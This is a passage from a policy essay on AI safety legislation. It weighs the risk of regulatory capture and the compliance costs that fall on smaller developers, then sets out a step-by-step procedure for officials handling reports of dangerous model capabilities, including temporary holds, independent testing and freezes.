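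A company that helps write a rule will probably suggest one it can meet. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, makes this point about the leaked draft but credits Anthropic for a test that a court could enforce. State legislation gives this criticism some support. The think tank CSIS compared state and international rules through June 2026 and found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while the modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law (*Toward a Federal Framework*). When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it noted that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers were already doing.

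Supporters answer that these rules exempt small companies, an argument Anthropic also made for SB 53. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill covers only the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's duties also increase with a developer's size, and only the very largest developers would need a permanent outside verifier.

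That answer is good for a start-up with 20 employees but weaker for a follower just above a threshold. Suppose that publishing a framework and paying for yearly audits cost any developer $30 million a year. A company that spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, would use 9% of that budget to comply. A company that spent $10 billion would use 0.9%. The real costs probably rise with size, which would narrow the gap, but they are still more likely to burden a developer like Birch than one like Alder.

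Exemptions can also become too generous. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If training became much cheaper, a small developer could build a dangerous model that the Act wouldn't cover. Anthropic's framework suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities. That would deal with this problem better if small developers could get their models tested at public expense. Free testing would also remove some of the large companies' advantage.

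Complying with a disclosure rule costs a follower money, while a freeze delays it, so an official should consider the two separately. A law could be cheap for Birch to obey and still contain an emergency power that Alder could exploit to freeze Birch.

### Handling a report, from the first day to the last

The following procedure suits a trigger that allows a short hold on all developers, then a freeze only on those whose models show the danger. It uses the time limits suggested earlier, including 90 days for the freeze. An official under a different law can keep the order of the steps and change the time limits.

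1. On the first day, find out who can already use the reported capability. If members of the public can, restrict that model before considering anyone's unfinished training. Order the reporter to preserve its logs, and ask for an index of all relevant tests, the date on which it first saw the result, and a list of the models it will go on selling or using internally.
2. Before ordering a hold, write down the chance that the danger is real, the harm a hold would prevent each day and what the hold would cost each day. Give the developers a chance to respond first, unless a delay of a few hours could be dangerous. If the reporter wants its rivals to stop, collect its bond. Send every developer affected the reasons in writing, without details that would help an attacker.
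3. By the third day, choose a government tester and two outside evaluators, and check who pays them. Appoint one person to speak to the public. Forbid everyone who knows about the report to trade on it.
4. By the tenth day, have the testers repeat the central result on the reporter's model, using at least one new task. They should run the same task on freely available models. Let frozen rivals see the evidence and challenge it before someone who did not order the hold. The FRONTIER Act's timetable of up to 40 days would be too slow for this.
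5. On day 14, end the hold unless at least one tester has reproduced the result. If one has, extend it to day 30 and use the time to test the rivals' models.
6. By day 30, decide about each developer separately. An order should name the models and the activities it stops, give the evidence, and set a test that would end the restrictions. If the reporter has a fix, try it on a rival's model before freezing that rival. Release every developer whose model does not show the capability, but test it again as its training continues.
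7. During the freeze, let any developer apply to leave early, and answer within 14 days, the limit in the FRONTIER Act. Check computing use and logs for hidden training. If only the reporter can pass the exit test, look for a fault in the test.
8. About two weeks before the freeze expires, repeat the central test on each frozen model with its current safeguards. Renew the order, for up to 60 days, only for models that still show the danger. If the new results are missing or unclear because the testers ran out of time, let the order lapse. If a developer refused to give them access, keep its own model frozen until it does.
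9. When the freeze ends, return the bond if the testers confirmed the report, and send any sign of a knowing or reckless falsehood to the prosecutors. Publish how the case turned out. Keep a count of how many reports proved sound, including those that arrived just before a rival's launch, so that the next official can start from a measured rate instead of a guess.
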